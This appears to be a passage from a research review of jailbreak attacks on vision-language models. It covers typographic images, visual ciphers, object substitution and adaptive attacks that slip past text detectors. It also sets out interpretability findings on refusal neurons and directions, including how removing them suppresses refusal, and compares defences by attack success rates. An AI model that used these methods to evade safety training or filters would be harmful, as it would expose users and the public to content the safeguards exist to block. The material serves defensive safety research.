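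The results from Azulay and colleagues also allow a comparison between the most successful text attack and the most successful image-borne attack on each model. With up to five attempts, images led by about 30 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8 on Gemini 3 Flash and 6 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Text led by 10 points on GPT-5.2, and the two were within 3 points of each other on both Qwen models. This comparison favors images, because the study included nine image-borne attacks and only three text attacks, which gave images more chances to produce a high score. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also not tested on riddles, the most effective text attack on GPT-5.2 and Haiku. None of the text attacks was a role-play template of the kind that dominates JailBreakV-28K.

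A ranking of image and text attacks has to specify the attack as well as the model, as results for Gemini 3 Flash show. Typed instructions beat instructions shown in images by 34 points in Wang's study, but a visual cipher beat its typed counterpart in Azulay's. These results could both be correct, because Gemini 3 Flash may be good at refusing ordinary writing in images but worse at refusing a request it has to decode from symbols.

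## Why a model may refuse words and not pictures

The usual explanation is that vision-language models learn what images mean but not which ones to refuse. Gong and colleagues proposed this in 2023 to explain why FigStep worked, calling visual embeddings "only semantically but not safely aligned" with those of the backbone. On this account, a model could understand a harmful request shown in an image and answer it, even if it would refuse the same request typed as text.

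### The embedding plots

Gong and colleagues took their questions on illegal activities, hate speech and malware, and had GPT-4 write 50 harmless counterparts for each topic. They put every question into three forms: a plain typed question, a fully typed list with an instruction to complete it, and a FigStep image. For each version, they recorded the hidden vector from the backbone's last layer, then used t-SNE to plot the vectors in two dimensions.

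On LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups in both typed forms but overlapped when shown as FigStep images. The typed list ended with almost the same instruction as FigStep, so that instruction alone can't explain the overlap.

On CogVLM, the questions overlapped in all three forms. Gong and colleagues suggest this is because CogVLM adds visual modules to every layer of the backbone, which tightly couples its visual and textual parts. Its trouble with typed questions without an image may also have contributed.

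A two-dimensional plot loses a lot of information. Llama 2 7B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, and t-SNE reduces them to two while trying to keep close neighbours together. Two clear groups on the plot are fairly good evidence that the original vectors differ, but an overlap is weaker evidence that they are similar, because the plot may have left out the difference. The plot also can't show whether the backbone uses the difference when it refuses.

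A probe, a simple classifier trained on the vectors, avoids the first problem. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell safe requests from unsafe ones inside LLaVA-1.5 7B and MiniGPT-4 7B. The probes were about 90% accurate in the middle layers when a written caption replaced the image, but about 65% accurate with the image itself. This supports the 2023 plots, although 65% is still better than guessing, so the images made safe and unsafe requests harder to tell apart but not indistinguishable.

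### Words in an image and pictures of a subject

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) is the most detailed test on newer models. It covers ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Six have a vision encoder attached to an existing backbone. Developers describe the other four (Gemma 4, GLM-4.1V and two versions of Qwen3.5) as natively multimodal.

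The researchers delivered 472 forbidden requests in several ways. In the two image conditions below, the typed text was a neutral question asking for the steps of the activity in the image, and the image showed either the written request or a harmful picture related to it. GPT-4o decided whether each response was a refusal.

| Model | Typed request, no image | Neutral question, words in image | Neutral question, harmful picture |
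|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 72.3% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 95.1% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 93.9% | 50.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 87.1% | 55.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% | 10.4% |
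| Average | 92.6% | 87.5% | 65.3% |

Every model refused words in an image more often than pictures. Li and colleagues suggest that reading the words reactivates the refusal training that the model received on text. A model that can read can turn a picture of the words "plum jam" into something close to the typed words. A photograph of plums simmering in a pan contains no words, so the model has to work out both what the request is and that it is forbidden.

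This changes the 2023 account, because the main divide on these models is between written language and depicted scenes rather than between typed text and images in general. The original FigStep experiments contained a hint of this, since a plain question written in an image rarely worked on LLaVA.

The refusal rates in the typed column are probably a little too high compared with the other two, because the researchers kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as text. That selection doesn't explain the gap between words and pictures. Some of the gap may instead come from models failing to recognize what a picture shows, since pictures are easier to misunderstand than sentences. A judge that can only answer "refuse" or "comply" has no good label for a response about the wrong subject, such as a recipe for chutney.

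The researchers also paired the images with unrelated, harmless questions, so any refusal was an over-refusal. On average, the models refused 2.6% of these questions without an image, 13.9% with an ordinary photograph, 18.0% with a harmful picture and 29.2% with a forbidden request written in the image. Compared with an ordinary photograph, a harmful picture raised the refusal rate by only about 4 points, while a written request raised it by about 15. The two versions of Qwen3.5 were exceptions and refused no more often with a forbidden request in the image than with an ordinary photograph.

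If reading the words in an image reactivates a model's text refusal, a defence that describes the image in words before the model answers should help most with photographs, provided the description names the forbidden subject. Models that read images better should also refuse typographic images more often, even without more safety training. However, developers may have added typographic images to their safety training after FigStep appeared, which could produce the same pattern of refusals. Researchers have to examine the models' internals to distinguish these explanations.

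### Finding the neurons behind a refusal

Li and colleagues searched each backbone for neurons that cause refusals. They define a neuron as a single number computed by one component of a layer, and each model has about a million candidates.

The researchers narrowed the search by probing each model. They gave it 900 harmful and 900 harmless typed requests, then kept the harmful ones it refused and the harmless ones it answered. They trained classifiers to distinguish these two groups by neuron activity, and selected the neurons that differed most between them. Sorting the requests by the model's behaviour was important because a search based only on subject matter might find neurons that respond to a harmful topic rather than neurons involved in refusing to discuss it. This left between 1,800 and 2,300 candidates in each model, and the researchers took up to 500 of the strongest to the next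 stage.

A neuron can be active during a refusal without helping to cause it. To check, the researchers used activation patching: they ran a harmful request again, but replaced one neuron's value with its average value on harmless requests. For neuron $n$ and request $q$, the effect was

$$E(n, q) = R(q) - R_n(q),$$

where $R(q)$ is the probability that the reply's first token begins a standard refusal, and $R_n(q)$ is the same probability with neuron $n$ patched. They averaged this over 250 requests and compared it with the effect of patching 300 control neurons. A neuron counted only if its effect was clearly larger, after a correction for the number of neurons tested.

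Some neurons act as backups, taking over only when others stop working, so a single search can miss them. The researchers therefore searched three times. After each of the first two searches, they held all the confirmed neurons at their average activation on harmless inputs. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three searches found 76, 22 and 7 neurons.

The models had between 48 and 130 of these text safety neurons, with an average of 88, or less than 0.01% of all neurons. Silencing them together, by holding each at its average value for harmless requests, lowered a model's refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on similar typed requests and by 2 to 21 points on a separate set. The models otherwise worked much as before, with exam scores changing by at most 0.3 points on the seven models tested.

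The neurons don't have the same effect in every model. On the separate set of requests, silencing them in Qwen3.5-9B reduced the use of stock refusal phrases by 30.5 points, but refusals as judged by GPT-4o fell by only 7.5 points. In that model, the neurons seem to affect how a refusal is worded more than whether the model refuses. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the corresponding reductions were 22.5 and 21.0 points.

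### The missing picture neurons

The same search with pictures found at most nine neurons in any model, even though it covered one more type of component than the text search. The researchers used 2,417 harmful pictures and as many harmless ones, always with the neutral question. The search found no neurons in Gemma-4-31B, although that model refused more than 90% of the harmful pictures. It also found none in GLM-4.1V, but that model refused so few pictures that there was little to find.

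Silencing these visual neurons reduced refusals of similar pictures by a median of 17 points. On pictures from other sources, the change in refusals ranged from a drop of 6.3 points to a rise of 3.7. About 82% of the harmful pictures used in the search came from a single dataset, so the neurons may respond to features of that dataset rather than to harmful pictures in general.

Silencing the text neurons had a much clearer effect on pictures. With the neutral question and a harmful picture, it reduced refusals by about 20 points on average, while silencing the visual neurons raised them by about 5. Models therefore seem to use some of the same neurons to refuse pictures and typed requests. The pattern held for most of the natively multimodal models too, which suggests that it doesn't depend on attaching an encoder to a finished text model.

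But these neurons can't explain all the refusals of pictures. The average refusal rate started at 65%, so a 20-point drop left most of the refusals in place. The published results for the neutral question cover only pictures, not words in an image. Silencing the text neurons while a model reads a request written in an image would test the reactivation explanation more directly. A sharp fall in refusals would support it, while little change would mean the model probably learned to refuse typographic images in some other way.

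### Five directions or fifty?

A model can also represent something as a pattern across many neurons, which researchers call a direction. The best-known example is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues found in 13 open chat models. As *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) explains, it comes from comparing a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests:

$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^h|}\sum_{p \in D^h} h_\ell(p) - \frac{1}{|D^b|}\sum_{p \in D^b} h_\ell(p).$$

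Here $h_\ell(p)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for prompt $p$, and $D^h$ and $D^b$ are the harmful and harmless sets. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, while removing it stops the model from refusing harmful ones. GCG's optimised suffixes work partly by suppressing activation along this direction, so a text jailbreak and an image can both succeed by keeping that activation weak.

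Li and colleagues asked how many directions matter for each kind of input. They found the $k$ directions that best separated harmful from harmless inputs at one layer, then removed them:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(h \cdot v_i)v_i.$$

The researchers conclude that about five directions capture the effect for text, while pictures need at least 50. The detailed results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B are less clear. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate, measured by stock refusal phrases, fell when they removed either the selected directions or the same number of random ones.

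| Directions removed | Text, selected | Text, random | Pictures, selected | Pictures, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 33 | 11 |
| 20 | 6 | 2 | 37 | 15 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 | 53 | 25 |
| 100 | 7 | 3 | 43 | 16 |

For text, the effect of removing directions levels off after five, but it is so small that the model still refuses nearly as often as before. For pictures, removing the first direction alone accounts for 30 of the 53 points by which refusals fall. Removing more random directions also reduces refusals more. After subtracting this random effect, the drop for pictures is 25 points with one direction, 22 with five and 28 with fifty. These drops are similar, so the results for this model provide little support for the claim that pictures need at least 50 directions.

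Three Qwen3-VL models fit the claim better. Going from five directions to 50 increased the effect by 35, 15 and 9 points on pictures and by 2, 5 and 5 points on text. But the published random comparison covers only Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the shortage of visual neurons is better evidence of a difference between text and pictures than the number of directions is.

Directions that separate harmful inputs from harmless ones also may not control refusal. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) found in *Compositional Unalignment* that models can recognise harm that arises only when an image and a text are combined, without this recognition determining whether they refuse.

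Li and colleagues caution that visual information may be spread over many directions, whether or not it relates to safety. If refusal of pictures is also spread out, a defence that strengthens a few neurons or directions would probably miss much of it. Li and colleagues recommend training on visual representations directly instead of relying on text refusal to carry over to pictures.

### Images that make a request look safe

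Zou and colleagues instead propose that adding an image shifts the model's activations towards those of safe requests. They applied the probe they had trained on requests with captions to requests with images. It labelled about 95% of the safe requests as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones.

To measure the shift, they compared two differences between average activations:

$$s = \bar{x}_{\text{safe text}} - \bar{x}_{\text{unsafe text}}, \qquad m = \bar{x}_{\text{with image}} - \bar{x}_{\text{text only}}.$$

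The vector $s$ points from unsafe to safe activations, and $m$ is the change in activations caused by the image. A cosine similarity of 1 means that they point the same way. The similarity was above 0.7 for requests that got past the model's refusals and below 0.2 for requests that failed. Even blank images moved activations somewhat towards the safe side.

The researchers then removed the part of each request's shift that pointed along $s$. On LLaVA-1.5 7B, this cut FigStep's success rate from 62.4% to 8.5%, judged by whether the response contained refusal phrases. The correction uses a written caption as its reference, and its effect along $s$ is

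$$\hat{x}\cdot s = x_{\text{image}}\cdot s - (x_{\text{image}} - x_{\text{caption}})\cdot s = x_{\text{caption}}\cdot s.$$

The corrected request looks exactly as safe or unsafe along this direction as it would with a caption instead of an image, and the model refuses much more often. This fits the shift account, but it also fits the idea that putting an image into words reactivates the model's refusal behavior for text.

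*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests this more directly on the same model, LLaVA-1.5 7B. The model refused all 63 test prompts without an image but only 10 with one. When the study removed the typical change in activations that an image causes at one layer, the model refused 39 of the prompts with images. Removing a random direction of the same size brought the model's output no closer to its text-only behaviour. Images therefore seem to weaken refusals on LLaVA-1.5 by shifting activations in a particular direction, although this shift accounts for only about half of the lost refusals.

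On newer models, however, attaching a blank image to a typed request does not consistently lower the refusal rate. Across the ten models that Li and colleagues tested, the average was 92.6% without an image and 92.5% with a blank one. Qwen3-VL-2B became 10 points more likely to refuse, while GLM-4.1V became about 7 points less likely. A harmful picture did lower the refusal rate on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 90.7% to 76.9%, even though the forbidden request was still typed in full. In about half of the cases where it switched to complying, the model mentioned the image first. So a shift that makes requests look safer may still matter on some models, but it seems to depend on the image's content.

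*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) argues that images move the model from its refusal state into a separate "jailbreak state". In tests on LLaVA-1.5 7B, it found that this shift was closely associated with successful jailbreaks.

These two versions of the shift account call for different corrections. If a harmful request merely looks safe to the model, a defence should undo the movement towards safe requests. If there is a separate jailbreak state, that correction might miss it, and the defence should instead undo the movement towards that state. Neither correction would help against a typed jailbreak sent without an image, because there would be no image-induced shift to undo.

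### Does refusal come before understanding?

Azulay and colleagues looked inside two Qwen3-VL models to see why replacing a forbidden object with a harmless one, such as the boot in the preserving pan, worked. They call their findings preliminary.

They first measured how strongly the refusal direction appeared in Qwen3-VL-32B. In the later layers, it was strongest for harmful text, weaker for harmful images and close to its lowest level for images in which a harmless object had replaced the harmful one. This fits the refusal rates Li and colleagues found for words and pictures, though they tested different models and requests.

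The second experiment applied the logit lens to Qwen3-VL-8B. This method converts a model's intermediate activations into the words it would be most likely to produce if it answered at that point. The researchers tested 20 images containing dangerous objects, then the same images with those objects replaced by harmless ones. After the replacement, words for the dangerous object remained prominent in the middle and later layers, while words for the harmless object dropped sharply there and recovered only in the final layer. In the boot example, the model would detect a boot but still infer "jam" from the pan and the plums around it.

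Azulay and colleagues suggest that the model may check whether to refuse before it has interpreted the whole request. If so, a filter that looks only at individual objects in an image would miss the harmful request. A defence would work better if it checked again after the model had interpreted the request, either late in processing or in the finished answer.

The evidence that the check comes first is weak, because the refusal signal normally peaks in later layers, where the dangerous words also appear. The two measurements also come from different models, and the logit lens prompt asked for a one-word description of the object rather than an answer to a forbidden request. A simpler explanation is that the model infers the dangerous meaning, but the inference doesn't trigger a refusal.

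The refusal signal was also much weaker when a harmless word replaced the forbidden one in typed text. This suggests that disguising a request matters at least as much as whether it comes as text or an image. It may help explain why a model can refuse a request written clearly in an image but answer one that it has to infer.

### Too few pictures in safety training

The simplest explanation is that models haven't seen enough harmful images during safety training. This was almost certainly true of early models such as LLaVA-1.5, but it is harder to check for newer models without knowing what their safety data contained.

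*Steering to Say No* (2026) found that images contributed only weakly to refusals in its experiments with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations. To correct this, the researchers added a training signal that compares activations for images that should and shouldn't lead to a refusal. The signal leaves out the text so that the system can't learn to refuse from the text alone.

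Architecture alone doesn't determine how often a model refuses harmful pictures. Qwen3.5-9B and its thinking variant refused typed requests almost equally often, at 99.6% and 98.5%, but they refused harmful pictures 93.4% and 50.8% of the time. The gap could come from differences in training or from the reasoning that the thinking variant does before it answers.

A shortage of harmful images in the training data is compatible with most of the other accounts. It could explain why images shift activations towards "safe", or why a model recognises a dangerous scene without refusing the request. If so, adding harmful pictures paired with refusals should raise the refusal rate for photographs more than for typographic images, which most models already refuse. Azulay and colleagues recommend including visual jailbreaks in the training data. A harder test would use a kind of image left out of training,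 since a model that had only learned to recognise the training examples would still answer those requests.

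## Which defences cover which kind of attack

Liu and colleagues classify defences by whether they act on the input, the encoder, the generator or the output. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups them by whether they obfuscate the prompt, evaluate the output, or align or fine-tune the model. Where a defence acts determines what information it has. If the request for plum jam is in an image, a filter on the typed text receives only a bland instruction, while a filter on the answer receives the recipe.

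### Two benchmarks that compare defences

Papers that introduce a defence tend to test it with their own attacks, data and judges, so their results are hard to compare. Two benchmarks instead run many attacks and defences through a single pipeline.

*MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four defences on up to six open models, including LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-4. It used 200 HarmBench requests and six attacks: FigStep, the combined images from MM-SafetyBench, HADES, and three methods that optimise pixels. HADES combines written words, a generated picture with amplified harmful content, and optimised pixels. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the attack success rates are out of date. But the study also measured how each defence affected the models' ordinary abilities, using MM-Vet, a test of skills such as recognition, text reading and maths, scored from 0 to 1.

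Weng and colleagues' choice of judge made a large difference. Without any defence, FigStep's average success rate was 51.7% according to GPT-4 and 25.1% according to the HarmBench classifier. They suspect that models often describe the harmful content of an image without answering the request, and that GPT-4 counts these descriptions as harmful. They used the HarmBench classifier for all their defence results.

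*OmniSafeBench-MM* is the larger and later benchmark. It tests 13 defences on GPT-4o and two more on LLaVA-1.5, against four attacks:

- FigStep;
- CS-DJ, which distracts the model from the harmful content by changing the visual layout;
- MML, which disguises the request and has the model decode it;
- HIMRD, which splits the harmful intent between text and image.

A judge scores each answer for harmfulness $H$ from 1 to 10, and for alignment with the request $A$ and detail $D$ from 1 to 5. An attack succeeds only if

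$$H \ge 3, \quad A \ge 3 \quad \text{and} \quad D \ge 3.$$

A harmful but vague answer counts as a failure. The defence tests do not measure how much the defences hinder harmless users. GPT-4o is also now an old model.

Neither benchmark tests its defences against a text-based transfer attack. The pixel attacks in *MMJ-Bench* include a typed request, but it is plain, with no role-play or persuasion. Almost all the results below therefore concern image-borne attacks.

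### Checking the image before the model answers

The simplest check uses a text-recognition tool to extract any writing from an image, then a classifier to decide whether the words are harmful. This can catch typographic attacks, but not attacks that use a photograph with no writing in it. It could also flag harmless images that contain alarming words, such as a newspaper page or a medicine leaflet.

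Gong and colleagues tested this defence against FigStep in 2023. The text-detection tool detected 88.98% of the text, but two classifiers judged only 40% and 30% of it harmful, so the main problem was classifying the words rather than reading them. The classifiers may have passed text from the three SafeBench topics that concern professional advice, but that would explain at most about 30 of the 60 or 70 percentage points they missed.

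Gong and colleagues also built adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the text detector. One variant hid the writing from the detector and still succeeded on 80% of questions about illegal activities, 38% about hate speech and 80% about malware. Those rates were at most 6 percentage points below the ordinary version's. This variant requires access to the model's vision encoder, so it mainly threatens open models.

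A multimodal guard model is a more ambitious check. It takes the image and the text together and decides whether to let the request through. *OmniSafeBench-MM* tested four guard models in front of GPT-4o:

| Guard on the input | FigStep | CS-DJ | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.67% | 23.00% | 56.60% | 12.87% |
| LlavaGuard | 9.20% | 21.40% | 56.27% | 12.13% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 9.40% | 21.60% | 55.67% | 1.27% |
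| GuardReasoner-VL | 8.47% | 19.07% | 55.60% | 3.00% |
| QGuard | 2.60% | 18.67% | 0.13% | 1.13% |

Llama Guard 4 stopped nearly all the successful HIMRD attacks but hardly any of the others. HIMRD leaves part of the harmful intent in the typed text, which may be what Llama Guard 4 detected. LlavaGuard did little against any of the attacks. Its developers built it partly to screen datasets for unsafe images, which is a different task from detecting images that contain harmful requests.

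QGuard looks far better, especially on MML. But it may have reacted to the disguise rather than the request, and the published results include no tests on harmless disguised messages that would check this.

GPT-4o already resisted more than 90% of the FigStep attacks, so a guard could help only with the rest. Those may well be the requests whose harm is least obvious, which would also be hard for a guard to detect.

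### Putting the picture into words

*Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) introduced ECSO, which relies on a model's ability to recognise an unsafe answer even after an image has led it to give one. The model first answers as usual, then checks its answer. If the answer seems unsafe, the model turns the image into text and responds again without the image. In our example, the backbone would receive a description of plums simmering with sugar, and its training on typed requests could then take effect.

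The method needs no extra training. On LLaVA-1.5 7B, the paper reports safety improvements of 37.6% on MM-SafetyBench's combined images and 71.3% on the VLSafe benchmark, and says that performance on common benchmarks held up. The last result is plausible, because the model answers a harmless request without the image only when the self-check raises a false alarm. But every user has to wait for the check, and a user who triggers the second step gets an answer based on a description that may leave out the detail they asked about.

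On GPT-4o, *OmniSafeBench-MM* found that ECSO lowered MML's success rate from 56.60% to 27.47%, CS-DJ's from 23.00% to 13.20%, and HIMRD's from 12.87% to 5.67%, but FigStep's only from 9.67% to 8.27%. This small drop fits the evidence that current models already treat legible words in an image much like typed words, so converting them to text, as ECSO does, adds little protection. The support is weak, though, because FigStep's success rate was already low without ECSO.

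ECSO's second step removes the image but leaves the text prompt in place, so it wouldn't help against a typed role-play prompt. The self-check might catch the answer, but neither benchmark tested this.

### Warning the model

A developer can add an instruction that tells the model to look for harmful content and refuse it. This takes almost no effort or compute, and it works on models whose weights the developer can't change.

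The warning that Gong and colleagues added to the system prompt in 2023 lowered FigStep's success rate from 90% to 80% on MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 64% on CogVLM, but the rate on LLaVA stayed at 92%.

AdaShield does much better. Its stronger version, AdaShield-A, uses a language model to refine the warning and adapts it to the input. In tests by Weng and colleagues, it lowered the average success rate from 25.1% to 0.9% for FigStep, from 22.2% to 2.0% for MM-SafetyBench's images and from 26.4% to 2.8% for HADES. On LLaVA-1.5 7B, FigStep's success rate fell from 50.5% to 0.6%, whereas Gong's warning had no effect on the 13B version of the same model. The two results come from different judges, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the content of the warning evidently matters a great deal.

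Another version, AdaShield-S, reduced the success rate on GPT-4o to 1.27% for FigStep and 1.40% for HIMRD, but MML still succeeded 37.93% of the time. A warning to look for harmful content may be less useful when the model has to decode the content first.

AdaShield's effect on ordinary ability varies by model, so a developer would need to check it on their own. Weng and colleagues describe the effect as minimal to positive. That fits the average MM-Vet score across the six models, which went from 0.300 to 0.295, but not LLaVA-1.5, whose score fell from 0.31 to 0.15. The score of its successor, LLaVA-1.6, rose from 0.31 to 0.37.

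MM-Vet may also miss some of the cost. It measures general skills, whereas over-refusal is most likely on harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

### Altering the image

Some defences change the image to try to break the attack. The crudest is to add random noise, which Gong and colleagues found did little against FigStep. If the model can still read the text in the image through the noise, it can still receive the request.

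Altering the image makes more sense against optimised pixels, whose effect can depend on small details. The CIDER detector denoises the image and compares its similarity to the typed request before and after. If the similarity drops too far, CIDER treats the image as an attack and the model refuses. Weng and colleagues ran 350 rounds of denoising on each image. CIDER lowered the average success rate of ImgJP, one of the pixel attacks, from 42.1% to 2.7%. It was less reliable against one variant of another pixel attack, whose success rate fell from 36.6% to 12.0%.

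CIDER's developers did not intend it for written or pictured requests, and Weng and colleagues did not test it on them. In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, CIDER made almost no difference to FigStep or MML.

JailGuard makes several altered copies of an input and compares the model's answers. The idea is that jailbreaks are fragile, so the answers will disagree more than they would for a harmless request. When Weng and colleagues tested it with rotated images, FigStep's average success rate fell from 25.1% to 12.0%, but on LLaVA-1.5 only from 50.5% to 38.5%. Weng and colleagues suggest that JailGuard does poorly because it relies on the model's own safety training. If a model complies with the harmful request for every rotated copy, the answers agree and JailGuard does not flag the attack.

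CS-DJ was an exception to these weak results on GPT-4o. JailGuard cut its success rate from 23.00% to 3.13%, CIDER to 3.20%, and UniGuard, which is meant to remove harmful features from the input, to 3.53%. Perhaps CS-DJ depends on a visual arrangement that all three disturb. Or JailGuard and CIDER, the two detectors, may reject any odd-looking image, in which case they could also block harmless collages.

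In *MMJ-Bench*, CIDER and JailGuard made the models much less capable at ordinary tasks. Across the six models, the average MM-Vet score fell from 0.300 to 0.193 with CIDER and to 0.185 with JailGuard. MiniGPT-4 13B dropped from 0.20 to 0.05 with JailGuard, which makes it nearly useless for ordinary work. Weng and colleagues attribute the losses to clean images that the detectors mistake for attacks, and say that the choice of threshold matters. JailGuard also requires more computation because it generates several answers for each request.

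JailGuard can alter typed text as well as images, so in principle it covers both channels, but the benchmark tests used only image-borne and pixel attacks.

### Training on images and text

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful images instead of putting checks around it. VLGuard is a dataset for this training that contains safe and unsafe image-text requests with suitable responses.

Weng and colleagues used it to fine-tune four models. Each took less than two hours on two graphics processors. They mixed in 5,000 ordinary helpful examples so that the models would not learn to refuse too much. Afterwards, neither LLaVA model gave a single harmful answer under any of the attacks. With zero successes in 200 requests, the true success rate of an attack could still be as high as about

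$$\frac{3}{200} = 1.5\%$$

at the usual 95% confidence level, but that is a huge improvement on the 50.5% that FigStep had achieved on LLaVA-1.5.

On Qwen-VL, FigStep's success rate fell only from 42% to 33%, and that of MM-SafetyBench's images from 27% to 25%. The same data and a similar procedure can therefore nearly eliminate an attack on one model but leave it largely effective on another, though it isn't clear why.

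VLGuard was the best of the four defences in *MMJ-Bench* at combining protection with ordinary ability, since the four models' average MM-Vet score stayed at 0.335. It even worked against pixel attacks on LLaVA, in which the forbidden request was typed, so the fine-tuned models can refuse a plain typed request that arrives with an image. The benchmark doesn't test whether they would refuse the same request inside a persuasive story.

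*OmniSafeBench-MM* also found large gains on LLaVA-1.5, where VLGuard reduced FigStep's success rate from 15.47% to zero and HIMRD's from 20.20% to 1.20%. MML's rose slightly, from 0.67% to 1.13%. (The paper's text gives different figures, 0.93% and 1.73%, but those are also very low.) The published percentages are consistent with 1,500 cases per attack, in which case the rise was from 10 successes to 17 and could easily be chance. That is too weak to support the paper's suggestion that fine-tuning may have created a new weakness. LLaVA-1.5 probably couldn't decode most of the MML requests even without VLGuard, so we can learn little from this test about whether VLGuard covers encoded requests.

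### Does training on text alone carry over?

Image-text safety data takes more work to produce than text-only data, so a defence that needs only text would be convenient if it also covered images. *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (Chakraborty, Shayegani et al., 2024) examines whether textual unlearning is sufficient. Unlearning tries to make a model forget harmful content instead of teaching it when to withhold that content. The forgetting may carry over to images because the same language backbone processes both typed and pictured requests.

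Azulay and colleagues argue that safety training on text does not automatically generalise to visual requests. Claude Haiku 4.5's weakness to the visual cipher supports this claim, as does FigStep's success in 2023 against a model whose backbone had learned to refuse typed requests.

Text training still helps somewhat against image attacks. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that newer models refuse harmful requests written in images almost as often as typed ones, and Wang and colleagues found that moving instructions into images made attacks less successful on average. Developers may also have trained some of these models on harmful images, so text training may not explain all of their resistance.

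These studies concern refusal, so they don't settle the question of unlearning. If unlearning fully removes the recipe for plum jam from a model, no text, image or other input can elicit it. But an image might still elicit the recipe if unlearning only suppresses the usual answer to certain typed wordings.

If the typed part of a benchmark's requests reveals the danger, a model could pass after text-only training even if that training did not carry over to images. *VLSBench* criticised this flaw. A convincing test would compare one model before and after text-only training, using requests whose typed part is harmless. The forbidden subject would be written in some images and pictured in others. Neither *MMJ-Bench* nor *OmniSafeBench-MM* tests textual unlearning as a defence.

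Refusal training on text alone does not seem to be enough. It seems to carry over well to plainly written words on recent models, less well to pictures, and unpredictably to ciphers. A developer who trained only on text should expect photographs to be the larger gap in the model's defences.

### Stepping in while the model works

A developer with access to the model's internals can also act during generation. HiddenDetect compares the model's hidden state $h$ with a vector $r$ that represents refusal:

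$$\cos(h,r)=\frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert r \rVert}.$$

It uses this similarity to calculate a safety score and identify unsafe prompts, without retraining the model. In principle, it applies to both typed requests and requests shown in images, because both pass through the backbone. *OmniSafeBench-MM* describes the method but gives no results for it.

A single detection threshold may not suit both text and images, because Azulay and colleagues measured a weaker refusal signal for images than for text, and a weaker one still for disguised objects. A detector tuned on typed requests might therefore miss harmful requests made through images, and would be even more likely to miss those that use disguised objects. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them, but would probably also cause more false alarms.

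Correcting the activations, as Zou and colleagues did on LLaVA-1.5, is another option, but it covers only requests that come with an image.

CoCa works on the model's word choices. At each step, it calculates the scores for possible next tokens twice, once with a safety instruction in the prompt and once without:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{with}} - z_{\text{without}}.$$

CoCa calculates the model's next-token scores with and without a safety instruction, then uses the difference to adjust the next token. This gives the instruction more influence than it would have as an ordinary warning. On LLaVA-1.5, CoCa reduced FigStep's success rate to about zero and HIMRD's from 20.20% to 0.33%, slightly better than VLGuard and without fine-tuning. Safety instructions may also make a model decline harmless questions, and amplifying them could make this worse, but *OmniSafeBench-MM* didn't measure it. Calculating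 two sets of scores also means each answer takes more computation.

### Checking the answer

An output classifier checks the model's answer before the user receives it. A successful attack on a vision-language model normally produces readable text, whether the request was typed, drawn or hidden in a cipher. The classifier doesn't have to decode the image, because the model has already done so. It also covers attacks that use a QR code decoded by a tool, even if no filter checks the tool's output.

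Azulay and colleagues tested output filtering on answers to their visual cipher, using Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, a guard model with only 0.6 billion parameters. It flagged most of the harmful answers and rarely flagged refusals. They conclude that output filtering could catch many successful attacks without major changes to the model, and encourage AI companies to use it as an extra layer of defence.

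The result is promising but narrow. The test covered only one of the paper's four attacks, although the introduction recommends output guards against all of them. It excluded partial compliance and misunderstandings, which are harder to classify, and counted both "controversial" and "unsafe" labels as detections. The low false-alarm rate applies only to refusals. It doesn't show whether the guard would block useful answers about medicines or computer security, which matters more to harmless users. Azulay and colleagues attribute the missed cases partly to the guard's small size and partly to mistakes by their own judges.

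The results on GPT-4o are less encouraging. *OmniSafeBench-MM* tested three defences that inspect the answer. Unlike the other two, MLLM-Protector also rewrites the harmful answers it detects.

| Check on the answer | FigStep | CS-DJ | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.67% | 23.00% | 56.60% | 12.87% |
| ShieldLM | 9.07% | 21.07% | 56.27% | 7.20% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.53% | 18.40% | 19.93% | 7.60% |
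| MLLM-Protector | 4.60% | 14.87% | 0.27% | 3.73% |

The paper's text says that ShieldLM and Llama Guard 3 achieved consistently low success rates, but its own results show that ShieldLM barely affected MML. A fairer comparison is the share of successful attacks that each defence removed:

$$1-\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{defended}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{undefended}}}.$$

Llama Guard 3 removed about 65% of MML's successful attacks but only 12% of FigStep's. MLLM-Protector removed more than 99% for MML, 52% for FigStep and 35% for CS-DJ. An output classifier works without information about how a request arrived, but its protection can still vary widely by attack, presumably because different attacks produce different kinds of answers.

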